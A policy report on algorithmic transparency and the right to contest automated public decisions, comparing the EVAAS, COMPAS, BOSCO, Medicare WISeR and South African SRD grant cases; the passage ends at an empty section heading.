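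The district argued that this was enough. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith disagreed, relying on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using drugs. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples before the controllers could have them retested. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked and had been able to question its director, but an appeals court held that they needed the chance to test the evidence themselves. Smith thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect, because a urine test detects a physical substance, while "effectiveness" is whatever the model measures.

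The district also said that a hearing officer could give the score as much or as little weight as he liked. Smith wrote that, given the district's own targets, it "beggars belief" that an officer could freely disregard the score.

The judge allowed the due-process claim to go to trial but did not rule that the district had broken the law. In his view, if a public agency cannot use a secret algorithm for such decisions without violating due process, a court should overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret intact. This puts the burden on the agency that chose the product. SAS was not a defendant, so the district had to defend its use of a model it could not inspect.

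The teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. Courts set a very low standard for rationality, and one of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith held that governments may use "blunt tools". On this reasoning, a district could use a crude formula to dismiss teachers, as long as the teachers could check the arithmetic.

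The two sides settled in October 2017. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using the system. The teachers' union AFT says more cautiously that the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added measures, set up a panel of staff and managers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, but had told the court it might return to EVAAS. A union statement reproduced in Ravitch's *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (2017) claimed that the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

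### A secret risk score at sentencing

A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) considered a criminal case involving a score calculated with a secret formula. Eric Loomis had received a six-year sentence for attempting to flee the police. The sentencing judge had seen his results from COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, would not reveal how it calculated the risk. Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that this secrecy prevented defendants from challenging the tool's scientific validity. He also objected to the tool's use of gender.

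The court upheld the use of the score but limited it. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reproduces the main limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

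The court also ordered that any report prepared for a sentencing hearing that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that the method is proprietary and that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, according to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court acknowledged that several analyses had raised concerns about how the tool's risk factors correlate with race.

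Loomis lost because the score had not been decisive: the sentencing judge had explained that other factors supported the result. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the vendor equivant, summarises the ruling the same way. The court had refused to let the vendor, then called Northpointe, submit its own arguments. The justice who disagreed with that refusal wrote, in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), that such submissions would become more important as courts relied more on such evidence. Northpointe could have explained more about the tool, though it would hardly have disclosed the formula.

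Wisconsin's court accepted the argument that the person deciding was free to ignore the score, though a very similar argument had failed in Houston. The facts partly justify the difference, since Houston had a target for removing teachers with low scores, while Wisconsin had instructions not to let the score determine the sentence. Neither court asked how a conscientious person can use a score they cannot examine.

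### Can a judge discount a score without examining it?

A judge who distrusts a COMPAS score needs only the authority to disregard it, because the judge can still sentence on the offence, the record and what the defendant says in court. Judges do sometimes set risk scores aside. After Kentucky introduced a risk tool, judges there drifted back to their earlier practice.

Giving the score the right amount of weight is much harder. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants rated "high risk" would not reoffend. The written warning applies equally to all 100, so a judge who responds by trusting every score a little less also trusts the 70 correct ones less, and still counts the score against the other 30. To do better, the judge would need a reason to doubt a particular score. Allegheny County's hotline staff had such reasons because they could open the records behind the score.

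The judge may also count the same fact twice. For example, a defendant's three earlier convictions may have raised the score, and the judge may then treat the convictions and the high score as two separate reasons for a longer sentence. A judge who does not know how much the convictions contributed to the score cannot correct for this, or tell whether the "independent" factors are independent of the score.

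Requiring independent reasons prevents a judge from relying on the score alone, but it is much less effective against a smaller influence. A judge who would have chosen four years without the score might choose six after seeing it. If the offence and the record could justify either sentence, the judge can honestly give reasons for six years without mentioning COMPAS. The ruling forbids using the score to make a sentence more severe, but an appeals court could not tell from the judge's reasons that this had happened.

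If judges wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, a defendant would know whether the score had mattered, but he still could not show that the score was wrong.

### Spain's electricity discount

BOSCO is much simpler than EVAAS or COMPAS because it applies rules that anyone can read. It checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on household electricity bills. In February 2026, 1.7 million households received the discount, which took between 42.5 and 57.5 per cent off their bills, according to La Nueva España's *El descuento de la luz para consumidores vulnerables* (2026). Most qualify because of low income. Others qualify as large families, pensioners on the minimum pension or recipients of Spain's minimum income benefit.

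People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO. The software checks government databases, including tax and social security records. It then reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, or that it could not complete the check. The company passes this result on to the applicant but sees nothing more itself, so it cannot explain any mistake the software makes.

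Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, reported that the software had wrongly refused the discount to widows and had asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require. In September 2018, it requested the source code to find out whether there were other errors. The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) describes what happened to that request in its judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025).

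| Date | Who decided | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The ministry | No reply, which counts as a refusal |
| February 2019 | Transparency Council | Refused because of intellectual property |
| December 2021 | Central administrative court | Refused because of intellectual property and security |
| April 2024 | National High Court | Refused for the same reasons |
| September 2025 | Supreme Court | Granted |

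In 2019 the Transparency Council required the ministry to give Civio a document describing what BOSCO does and how, and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. The first court thought these were enough to see whether BOSCO worked correctly. But a description shows how somebody intended the program to work, and the code may do something else.

The government mainly argued that the software did not matter legally, because the conditions for the discount are in published rules. A refused applicant only has to prove that she meets them, it said, and a court can decide this without knowing what the program did. The first court added that an administrative body, not a computer, makes the decision.

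Civio replied that no official takes part, so the program in effect makes the decision. The regulations quoted in the judgment support Civio on this point. Under them, the company enters the data, the program returns a result and the company informs the applicant. If the program cannot make the check, the company must reject the application, although the first court had believed that these applicants were only asked for more documents.

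Spain's Supreme Court recognised a principle of "algorithmic transparency". When public bodies automate decisions, they must give citizens the information they need to understand the basics of how the system works, which may require access to the source code. The court considered this especially important for social rights that protect disadvantaged people. It had ruled in earlier cases that public bodies must justify each limit on access and keep it proportionate to the harm they want to prevent.

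Civio did not have to show that BOSCO had harmed it, because the right to public information belongs to everyone. This was an advantage over the Houston and Wisconsin cases, which depended on somebody who stood to lose a job or their freedom. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, regards the judgment as a turning point. Before the ruling, Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) presented the case as a test of whether governments may hide how programs decide on people's rights.

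It is not publicly known whether the ministry has handed over the code since the ruling or, if it has, what Civio has found. The only confirmed disclosures are the two documents from 2019. A refused applicant has therefore gained nothing so far she could use in her own appeal.

### Four kinds of access

"Access to the algorithm" can mean access to its source code, its input data, its results on test cases, or the reasons for one person's result. Each provides different information, and a person may have one of them and still be unable to contest a decision.

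| | Houston teacher | Loomis | Applicant for the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Shows the method, but can't reproduce her score without the data | Shows the weights, but not how often the predictions come true | Can reveal errors nobody thought to test for |
| Data and inputs | Needs other teachers' data as well as her own | Can correct a wrong answer or conviction | Can correct a wrong income or household member |
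| Results on test cases | Show how easily a rating changes | Show how much one fact, such as age, changes the score | Show whether the program refuses people who qualify |
| Reasons in one case | Show which results lowered her score | Show what made him high risk | Show which condition she supposedly failed |

A Houston teacher needed the first two together. She already had a list of the pupils linked to her, so she could spot a child she had never taught, but she could not check the calculation. Giving every teacher the test results of thousands of children would have invaded the children's privacy, but an independent expert with the full code and data could have recalculated the scores in confidence and told each teacher whether hers was right.

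The source code would have been of limited help to Loomis. He doubted that the tool was scientifically valid, and testing that requires comparing past scores with what the people scored went on to do. For a Wisconsin defendant, the comparison required data from Wisconsin, which the court noted was missing. To contest his own score, Loomis also needed the reasons for it. If it was high mainly because of his age when he was first arrested, for example, his lawyer could have argued that his life had since changed, or that the judge had already taken his record into account.

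An applicant refused the Spanish discount could challenge the decision with only the reasons and the data, so the government was right that she does not need the code. If she is told "Your household's income was €400 above the limit", she can find the mistake and prove it with a tax return. But she has to guess which condition to dispute if she is told only that she "does not meet the requirements".

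Test cases would help people in groups like the widows, who share a problem without knowing it. An official or a charity could enter an invented widow who clearly qualifies and see whether the program refuses her. But testers find errors only in the situations they try. The rules list six special circumstances, such as disability or being a single parent, and three groups who qualify regardless of income. If each can be true or false, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations before counting differences in income and household size. Many of these are rare or impossible, but a tester who tries twenty could easily miss the one that fails. The risk of missing such errors is the best reason for Civio to want the code, although a large automated test by someone with access to the program might find most of them.

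The three cases also differ in whether a right answer exists outside the formula. In Spain, the law defines who qualifies for the discount, so a judge can award it to a widow without looking at BOSCO. Houston's district defined an effective teacher by her EVAAS score, so a teacher who disputed the score had nothing equally official to compare it with. In Wisconsin, nobody at a sentencing hearing can yet know whether the defendant will reoffend. Secrecy therefore harms the person affected more in Houston and Wisconsin than in Spain, even though only the Spanish court ordered disclosure.

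### The case for keeping formulas secret

A company that has spent years developing a model may refuse to sell it to public bodies if any rival can obtain it through an information request. Agencies would then have fewer products to choose from, and perhaps worse ones. This argument is reasonable for SAS and Northpointe, but it is weak for BOSCO, which the Spanish administration developed itself. The ministry objected that others could copy the program, but it was not selling the program, and the public had already paid for it.

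Trade secrecy also doesn't justify withholding everything from everyone. Under EU data protection law, a court or regulator can examine a credit agency's secrets and decide how much the applicant may see. A public body can require similar access for an auditor before it signs a contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Medicare faces the same choice about whether to require access from the contractors whose systems remain undisclosed.

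The Spanish government's more serious argument was about security. Its experts warned that attackers could search the code for "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that nobody responsible for the system yet knows about. The experts said attackers might then reach the databases connected to BOSCO, which show who is disabled or has suffered domestic violence, without the ministry noticing. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre agreed that revealing source code makes its vulnerabilities more serious.

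Hiding the code doesn't remove its vulnerabilities, and publishing it lets other experts report them. But this helps only if somebody competent looks and the ministry fixes the flaw before an attacker uses it. It may be better to release only the part that applies the eligibility rules and withhold the parts that handle passwords and database connections. Civio had proposed this as a fallback. The government answered that the risks affected the whole program and that Civio had not shown which parts were safe to release, though Civio could hardly have done so without seeing the code.

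People may also exploit a formula they understand, though how serious this is depends on what they can change. An applicant who learns exactly how BOSCO calculates income gains very little, since the limits are already public and the program checks income against tax records. Teachers in Houston already knew that test results counted and could drill pupils for the test. They might also have learned from the equations which pupils to avoid teaching.

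The argument is strongest for COMPAS, because a defendant who knew the weight of each question could shape his answers to lower his score. But this is a reason to hide the weights from people who have not yet answered. Once a defendant has completed the questionnaire, showing his lawyer how the answers produced the score would not let the defendant change them, though it might help the lawyer's next client.

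## Medicare's WISeR pilot: prior authorisation run by paid contractors

Since January 2026, Medicare has used six private companies to decide whether certain treatments meet its coverage rules. The companies use AI to help review doctors' requests, and they earn money only when they refuse coverage. Medicare's criteria are public, like the rules for Spain's electricity discount, but little is known about how the companies' software applies them.

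The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It applies to traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorisation. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, each of the six states has its own contractor: Cohere Health in Texas, Virtix Health in Washington, Innovaccer in Ohio, Zyter in Arizona, Humata Health in Oklahoma and Genzeon in New Jersey.

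The first year covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee surgery for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, left out emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the planned services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

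### From a request to a decision

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The doctor sends a request with the planned service, the diagnosis and supporting records, such as visit notes, test results and earlier treatments.
2. The contractor dismisses the request if essential information is missing, without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
3. The contractor uses its software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's criteria.
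4. Before the contractor refuses a request on medical grounds, a clinician must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria.
5. The contractor sends its decision to the doctor, with a copy to the patient, normally within three days. It has two days if waiting could endanger the patient.

The software can approve a request without a clinician's review, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). This puts the human check where a mistake would hurt the patient most. But if clinicians see only the requests that the software did not approve, they know that result before they open the file, which may make them more likely to reach the same one.

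Doctors don't have to ask for approval in advance. If they treat the patient first, the contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The doctor then has 45 days to send the records and risks not being paid for work already done.

### Who decides, who controls and who answers

The regional companies that process Medicare's claims still pay or deny them, but under WISeR they do so "based on the model participant's decision", according to a Senate document on Congress.wiki (2026). The "model participant" is the WISeR contractor.

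| | Formal authority | Operational control | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS | Sets the criteria, the list of services and the payment rule | Can audit decisions and remove a contractor, but doesn't decide each request | To Congress and the courts |
| WISeR contractor | Approves or refuses requests | Chooses the software and clinicians and organises their work | To CMS |
| Reviewing clinician | Must confirm a medical refusal | Depends on time, records and freedom to disagree | Mainly to the contractor |
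| Claims processor | Pays or denies the claim | Little, because it follows the contractor's decision | To CMS |
| Patient | Can appeal a denied claim | Depends on the doctor to send or resubmit a request | None |

A contractor is therefore both the vendor and the reviewer's employer. CMS can demand an explanation from it and impose consequences, but a patient can do neither. CMS also reviews the template for refusal letters, which must explain the decision in detail.

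### How the contractors earn their money

The guide's payment rule for refused requests amounts to this formula:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is what Medicare typically spends in the area when a patient receives the service, excluding the patient's own share. The discount is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, so the contractor earns nothing for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100 per cent for a score of at least 85, 95 per cent for a score from 60 to 84, and 90 per cent for a lower score. For treatment that has already taken place, the calculation starts from the claim instead of the benchmark.

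Suppose a procedure has a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 4 per cent. The contractor earns nothing for approving it, but for a refusal that stands it earns $480 with a good quality score and $432 with the worst.

Suppose the contractor receives 1,000 such requests, of which 200 don't meet the criteria. The table compares a contractor that refuses only those 200 with one that also refuses 100 valid requests.

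| Refusals | Wrong refusals that stand | Quality multiplier | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 200 invalid requests | 0 | 100% | $96,000 |
| 100 valid requests as well, 60 later reversed | 40 | 100% | $115,200 |
| The same, with the worst quality score | 40 | 90% | $103,680 |
| 100 valid requests as well, 90 later reversed, worst score | 10 | 90% | $90,720 |

In the third row, the contractor has the worst possible score and still earns $7,680 more than an accurate contractor. But it must pay to process the resubmissions, and the gain would disappear if each of the 60 successful ones cost $128. In the last row, refusing valid requests loses money even before these costs. The rule therefore deters wrongful refusals much better when doctors keep challenging them.

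CMS takes back the contractor's payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds, and withholds it if the contractor approves a resubmission within 120 days. It pays only once for repeated refusals in that period. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as one payment per beneficiary, but the guide treats a request made after 120 days as new, so the contractor can be paid again for refusing it.

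When a refusal is reversed, the contractor loses its reward but faces no fixed fine. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* provides a stronger threat by letting the agency withhold payments, demand a corrective action plan or remove a contractor for poor performance. Losing years of income would outweigh the gain from a few wrongful refusals, but this deters contractors only if CMS's audits find those refusals and the agency is willing to act.

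CMS also plans to exempt doctors who have made at least ten requests and had 90 per cent of them approved. Contractors may lower the approval threshold but not raise it. They have some reason to keep it at 90 per cent, because they can't earn anything by refusing an exempt doctor's requests. However, exemptions also save them the cost of reviews.

### Does the incentive reach the clinician?

The payment goes to the contractor, and the guide has no rule on how the contractor pays its clinicians, so it doesn't bar the contractor from rewarding them for refusals. The participation agreements between CMS and the contractors, which take precedence over the guide, could include such a bar.

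Even a strict bar would leave the contractor in charge of the clinicians' workload, training and targets. Staff at UnitedHealth's naviHealth reportedly lost control through a target for the length of patients' stays, not a bonus for each denial. A WISeR contractor could similarly weaken its clinicians' control by giving them too little time to find a reason to approve a request. In the example, each refusal they prevent costs their employer $480. There is no public evidence that a WISeR contractor has penalised clinicians for approving requests, but the payment rule gives it a reason to discourage approvals.

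Doctors can also find it hard to learn who reviewed a request. In Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice*, a questioner suggested that the company prove that physicians are involved in refusals by giving the physician's name, specialty and time of review. Virtix replied that doctors could ask its physicians about their background during a live discussion. This helps doctors who request a discussion, but those who receive only the refusal letter get no such proof.

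### Approval rates and waiting times

Cohere approved about 62 per cent of requests in Texas on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review, according to *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, a June 2026 PYMNTS article that cites Washington Post Intelligence. On those figures, Cohere later approved about 58 per cent of the requests it had not approved at first.

The published percentages don't show when the clinicians approved the 220. If they did so before Cohere had sent a refusal, they often departed from the first assessment, which would be good evidence of control. Approvals given after doctors had resubmitted would instead mean that many first refusals were wrong or were made because the requests lacked documents that the doctors could supply.

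The higher approval rate in Medicare Advantage, about 92 per cent, does not show that Cohere was too strict either. CMS selected services it considered prone to waste, so even a perfect reviewer might refuse more of them. Doctors were also still learning which documents to send.

Washington's figures are more worrying. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to records released by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation. Virtix and one other contractor together refused more than 20,000 requests. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, since contractors may refuse a request for inadequate paperwork.

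The evidence of delays is stronger, because a deadline is a clear standard. According to the records, contractors missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Healthcare Dive reported that by late June CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) explains that the order concerned late decisions. The order shows that CMS is willing to discipline a contractor, but not that CMS has checked whether the refusals were right.

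Medicare may deny a claim even after a prompt approval, because doctors also need a tracking number to claim payment. In Arizona the number often arrived days after the approval, and Medicare denied some claims as a result. CMS had told members of Congress that contractors took between one and about three days to decide. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), the members objected that these times seemed to leave out the wait for the tracking number.

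Some of these problems didn't come from AI. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software wasn't ready and said it would approve every request automatically until it was. Early approvals in Ohio under this arrangement wouldn't show whether patients needed the care. Doctors there also reported that Innovaccer's portal didn't fully work for weeks.

Some complaints described patients in severe pain while they waited. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, told KFF Health News that he had spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection because he didn't learn until his first trip that he needed approval (CBS News, *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*). Complaints can't show how common such experiences are, but they reveal harm that a contractor's average response time doesn't measure.

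### What a comparison group adds

Approval rates can't show how much care the pilot prevented. They leave out patients whose doctors decided not to request approval, and some refused patients would not have gone ahead with the treatment anyway. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without WISeR.

Comparing spending in the six WISeR states before and after the launch would be misleading, because it could credit the pilot with savings from a nationwide price change that took effect the same day. Skin substitutes made up 83 per cent of Medicare's spending on WISeR services in 2024. On the day the pilot began, CMS introduced a price of about $127 per square centimetre for most of them, down from the average of $1,470 that Medicare had paid in 2024. The agency expected this change alone to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 per cent.

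Neprash and Barnett avoided this problem by counting treatments and comparing the six states with the rest of the country. Their research letter, published on 26 October 2026, covered the two years before the launch and the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the other states, and the other WISeR services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that didn't yet need authorisation, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the reduction.

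Neprash pointed out that the comparison still can't separate unnecessary treatments from necessary ones. Some patients may also have had their treatment after June, in which case the pilot delayed their care but didn't prevent it. Independent specialists could help determine which treatments were necessary by reviewing a sample of refused requests without being told the contractor's decision. CMS also proposed tracking what happens to patients afterwards, including whether they need surgery or new pain medication instead.

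### What can happen after a refusal

A doctor can challenge a refusal before treatment, but the formal right to appeal begins only after the patient has been treated and Medicare has denied the claim.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Resubmission | The doctor, as often as needed | The contractor can approve the treatment before it takes place |
| Peer-to-peer discussion | The doctor, as part of a resubmission | A clinician with relevant expertise can reconsider the refusal |
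| Treatment, claim and appeal | The doctor or the patient, once Medicare has denied the claim | Medicare can pay for treatment that has already taken place |

Resubmission is most useful if the first request lacked a test result or an account of earlier treatments. The contractor again has three days to decide. A discussion is better if the doctor and the contractor disagree about what the records mean. The contractor must decide within 24 hours of the discussion, but doctors reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone to arrange one, and then a week or more for it to take place. In June, members of Congress asked CMS for figures on how often these discussions changed the result, which it had not published.

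The third route is risky. Before treating the patient, the doctor must warn them that Medicare is not expected to pay. The claims processor then automatically denies the claim because the contractor refused the request. Cohere Health likewise tells Texas doctors to provide the service, submit the claim, receive the denial and then appeal. An encounter for a nerve stimulator cost Medicare about $17,200 on average in 2024. Many patients could not risk having to pay for one themselves, and without the treatment they cannot use this right to appeal.

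A doctor or patient can win an appeal without inspecting the software, by showing that the patient's records meet Medicare's published criteria. But a successful appeal changes only that patient's payment, so CMS has to find any error that affects other people.

### CMS's case for the pilot

Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by providing treatment that patients don't need. CMS cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that the programme spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on such low-value care in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also cause pain, bleeding and infection. Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, said the pilot's purpose was to protect patients from "unscrupulous" doctors, not to deny care.

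Some evidence suggests that prior authorisation can work in Medicare. CMS had already required it for a group of hospital outpatient services, and half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar programme for non-emergency ambulance trips found no adverse effects on patients, as measured by emergency care, hospital stays and deaths.

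These results support checking some treatments in advance, but not necessarily paying the checker a share of the savings, a method CMS itself calls "novel". The agency benefits because it doesn't pay for reviews that save nothing. But the company profits from refusals while doctors profit from treatment, and these opposite incentives don't guarantee a fair decision. A fixed fee for each review would still reward speed without rewarding refusals.

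CMS expects software to make most approvals faster and the exemption to spare reliable doctors the paperwork. The early delays don't rule out either aim, but patients bore the effects of a launch that at least one contractor had said it wasn't ready for.

### The lawsuit and the votes in Congress

CMS began the pilot under a law that lets the health secretary test new ways to pay for care and waive some of Medicare's usual requirements, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Outside bodies have since tried to find out how the pilot works or to stop it.

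On 29 January 2026, EFF requested the contractors' agreements, any tests of their software for accuracy or bias, and CMS's audits. It sued on 25 March (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026) and had received about 1,800 pages by early November. EFF's case page lists the participation agreements, quality measures, status reports and CMS's letters to four contractors about their performance. EFF says important questions about the AI systems remain unanswered. The lawsuit has therefore made CMS's supervision easier to judge, but has revealed less about how the software assesses patients.

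On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that WISeR was legally a "rule" because it imposed new requirements on doctors. The conclusion allowed Congress to consider repealing it through a faster procedure that the Senate's minority can't block with a filibuster. The office did not decide whether the pilot harmed patients.

Democrats introduced repeal resolutions on 20 May, but Senate Republicans defeated the attempt in a party-line vote that summer. The House Appropriations Committee voted on 9 June to bar CMS from spending federal money on the pilot, according to National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). A committee vote doesn't change the law, and Congress had already dropped a similar ban from the previous year's spending act.

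The pilot was still running in early November 2026, and CMS planned to add more services. An internal document from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. Patients who need these may not be able to wait for a resubmission, let alone an appeal.

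## South Africa's relief grant: automated checks and the appeal against them

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant has published criteria, but its regulations barred refused applicants from giving the appeal tribunal new evidence. By contrast, a patient refused a treatment by a Medicare contractor may eventually win an appeal by showing that their medical records meet the published criteria. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria held that the ban on new evidence and the automated checks behind the refusals were unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not given judgment by 25 November 2026, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

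The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as temporary relief during the pandemic. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to around 8 million people aged 18 to 59. The Department of Social Development makes the rules, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides on applications and pays the grant.

### From an application to a refusal

Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, described a process with these steps:

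1. The applicant fills in an online form. It asks how they support themselves and how much money they received in the past month, including gifts.
2. SASSA looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, which may indicate another source of money.
3. SASSA checks with the applicant's bank how much money came into the account that month.
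4. If the checks indicate too much money or another source of support, SASSA refuses the grant.
5. The applicant has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal.

SASSA repeats the bank check every month, so people who already receive the grant can lose it. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that SASSA contracted six banks to run means tests from March 2025 to July 2027, citing documents that the group Open Secrets obtained.

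The income limit is R624 a month, and the bank check counts deposits towards it regardless of their purpose. Suppose a woman earns R300 in June from washing clothes, and a neighbour lends her R400 for her son's school shoes. Her deposits total R700, so she loses that month's R370 grant, which she would have kept without the loan. She still has to repay the neighbour, and if he also receives the grant, her repayment counts towards his limit.

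A single gift of R650 towards a funeral would disqualify somebody with no other money. People who share an account with relatives may lose the grant because of the relatives' money.

None of these checks requires machine learning. The bank check compares a sum with R624, and the database check looks for a person on a list, so a clerk could apply the same rules by hand. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) nevertheless treats the case as a warning about AI. The claimants' think tank, IEJ (2025), reports that SASSA also uses predictive profiling to find beneficiaries who may be committing fraud, but that is separate from the means test.

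As with a trained model, control requires somebody who can notice a wrong result and change it. The woman with the loan can work out why she lost the grant without seeing any source code, but this helps her only if she can explain the loan to a person who is allowed to take it into account.

### Errors in the databases

The database checks produced many wrong refusals from the start. In 2020, SASSA rejected 2.1 million applications because the applicants appeared in the unemployment insurance database. It later said that up to 85 per cent of those rejections, or almost 1.8 million, may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*.

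The claimants also cited a 2021 report by a university research unit, SALDRU, which found that the employment data was more than one to two years old, so people who had since lost their jobs could still appear employed. The report suggested that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent. This estimate predates SASSA's monthly checks of every applicant's bank account, so it does not measure today's error rate.

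The government accepted in court that the databases were unreliable, but expected applicants to correct their own entries. Twala called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

### What the High Court struck down

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, brought the case. They won on most points.

| Regulation | What it provided | Twala's order |
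|---|---|---|
| 3(2) | Applications only online | Invalid; people may also apply at SASSA's offices |
| 2(3)(c)(i) | Checks against databases | Invalid |
| 2(3)(c)(ii) | Means test through banks | Invalid |
| 6(c) | No new evidence on appeal | Invalid |
| 5(3)(a) | Payments limited to the year's budget | Invalid |
| 2(5) and 5(1) | R624 income limit and R370 grant | Invalid; the government must plan increases |

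Twala also ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money the person has a legal right to receive. The woman's loan is neither, so she would qualify.

National Treasury objected that not counting large loans and gifts would produce senseless results. The objection has some force, because a man whose sister voluntarily sends him R3,000 every month has no legal right to the money and so would apparently still qualify for the grant. Twala considered help from relatives immaterial because it doesn't relieve the state of its duty.

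The 2022 regulations made the bank check conclusive when it conflicted with the databases. The government argued that bank records gave the most accurate picture of an applicant's finances. Twala rejected this because both checks contained errors, and noted that SASSA itself had described the bank check as a "blunt instrument" in its reports. He also criticised the rules for leaving officials "unfettered discretion" to resolve conflicts. The two criticisms are hard to reconcile, since officials have no discretion if the bank check always prevails. The claimants had asked for a separate order on such conflicts, but he did not make one.

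The judgment was firmer on online-only access. The government had argued that people without a smartphone could borrow one from friends, relatives or, in rural areas, their chief. Twala replied that some applicants could not use a computer or had no reliable network, and that people could apply for other grants in person. He accepted that most people poor enough to qualify had no smartphone, computer or internet access. The claimants later estimated that online-only access shuts out about 14 per cent of eligible people, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). That estimate and Twala's finding may both be right if many people borrow a phone.

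Striking down both checks was a drastic remedy, because it would leave SASSA with only the applicant's own declaration and questionnaire unless the department wrote new rules. The claimants had offered a narrower alternative, under which SASSA would ignore the bank results until it had fixed the faults. Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but didn't suggest what should replace the two checks.

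### The fall to 5.6 million

According to Wits University's article, the updated digital application process reduced the number of beneficiaries from 16 million to 5.6 million. The judgment contains both numbers, but they aren't directly comparable. More than 16 million people benefited in the grant's "initial stages". The 5.6 million figure is the number of applications SASSA approved in April 2022, down from 10.9 million the month before.

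According to allAfrica, everyone had to apply again, and for the first time all applicants faced a monthly bank check. At the same time, the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350, and the department wanted to stay within a budget for 10.5 million people. After the limit rose to R624 in August 2022, the number of people paid each month recovered to about 7.5 million by October.

Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, and SASSA approved about 69 per cent of them in both months. The immediate reason approvals fell was therefore that fewer people applied, not that SASSA refused a larger share.

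This doesn't show that the automated checks worked properly. The lower limit probably discouraged better-off people from applying again, so the remaining applicants should have been poorer and SASSA should have approved a larger share. The bank check may have cancelled out that increase. But the figures can't show how many people the bank check wrongly refused, or how many didn't apply because they could only do so online.

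An earlier trial of a bank check gives more direct evidence. Rejections of pandemic grant applications rose significantly in the month SASSA added the check, and officials later agreed to reconsider it, according to the South African Government's *SASSA Plan Reduces SRD Grant Rejection Rates*.

### An appeal confined to the original data

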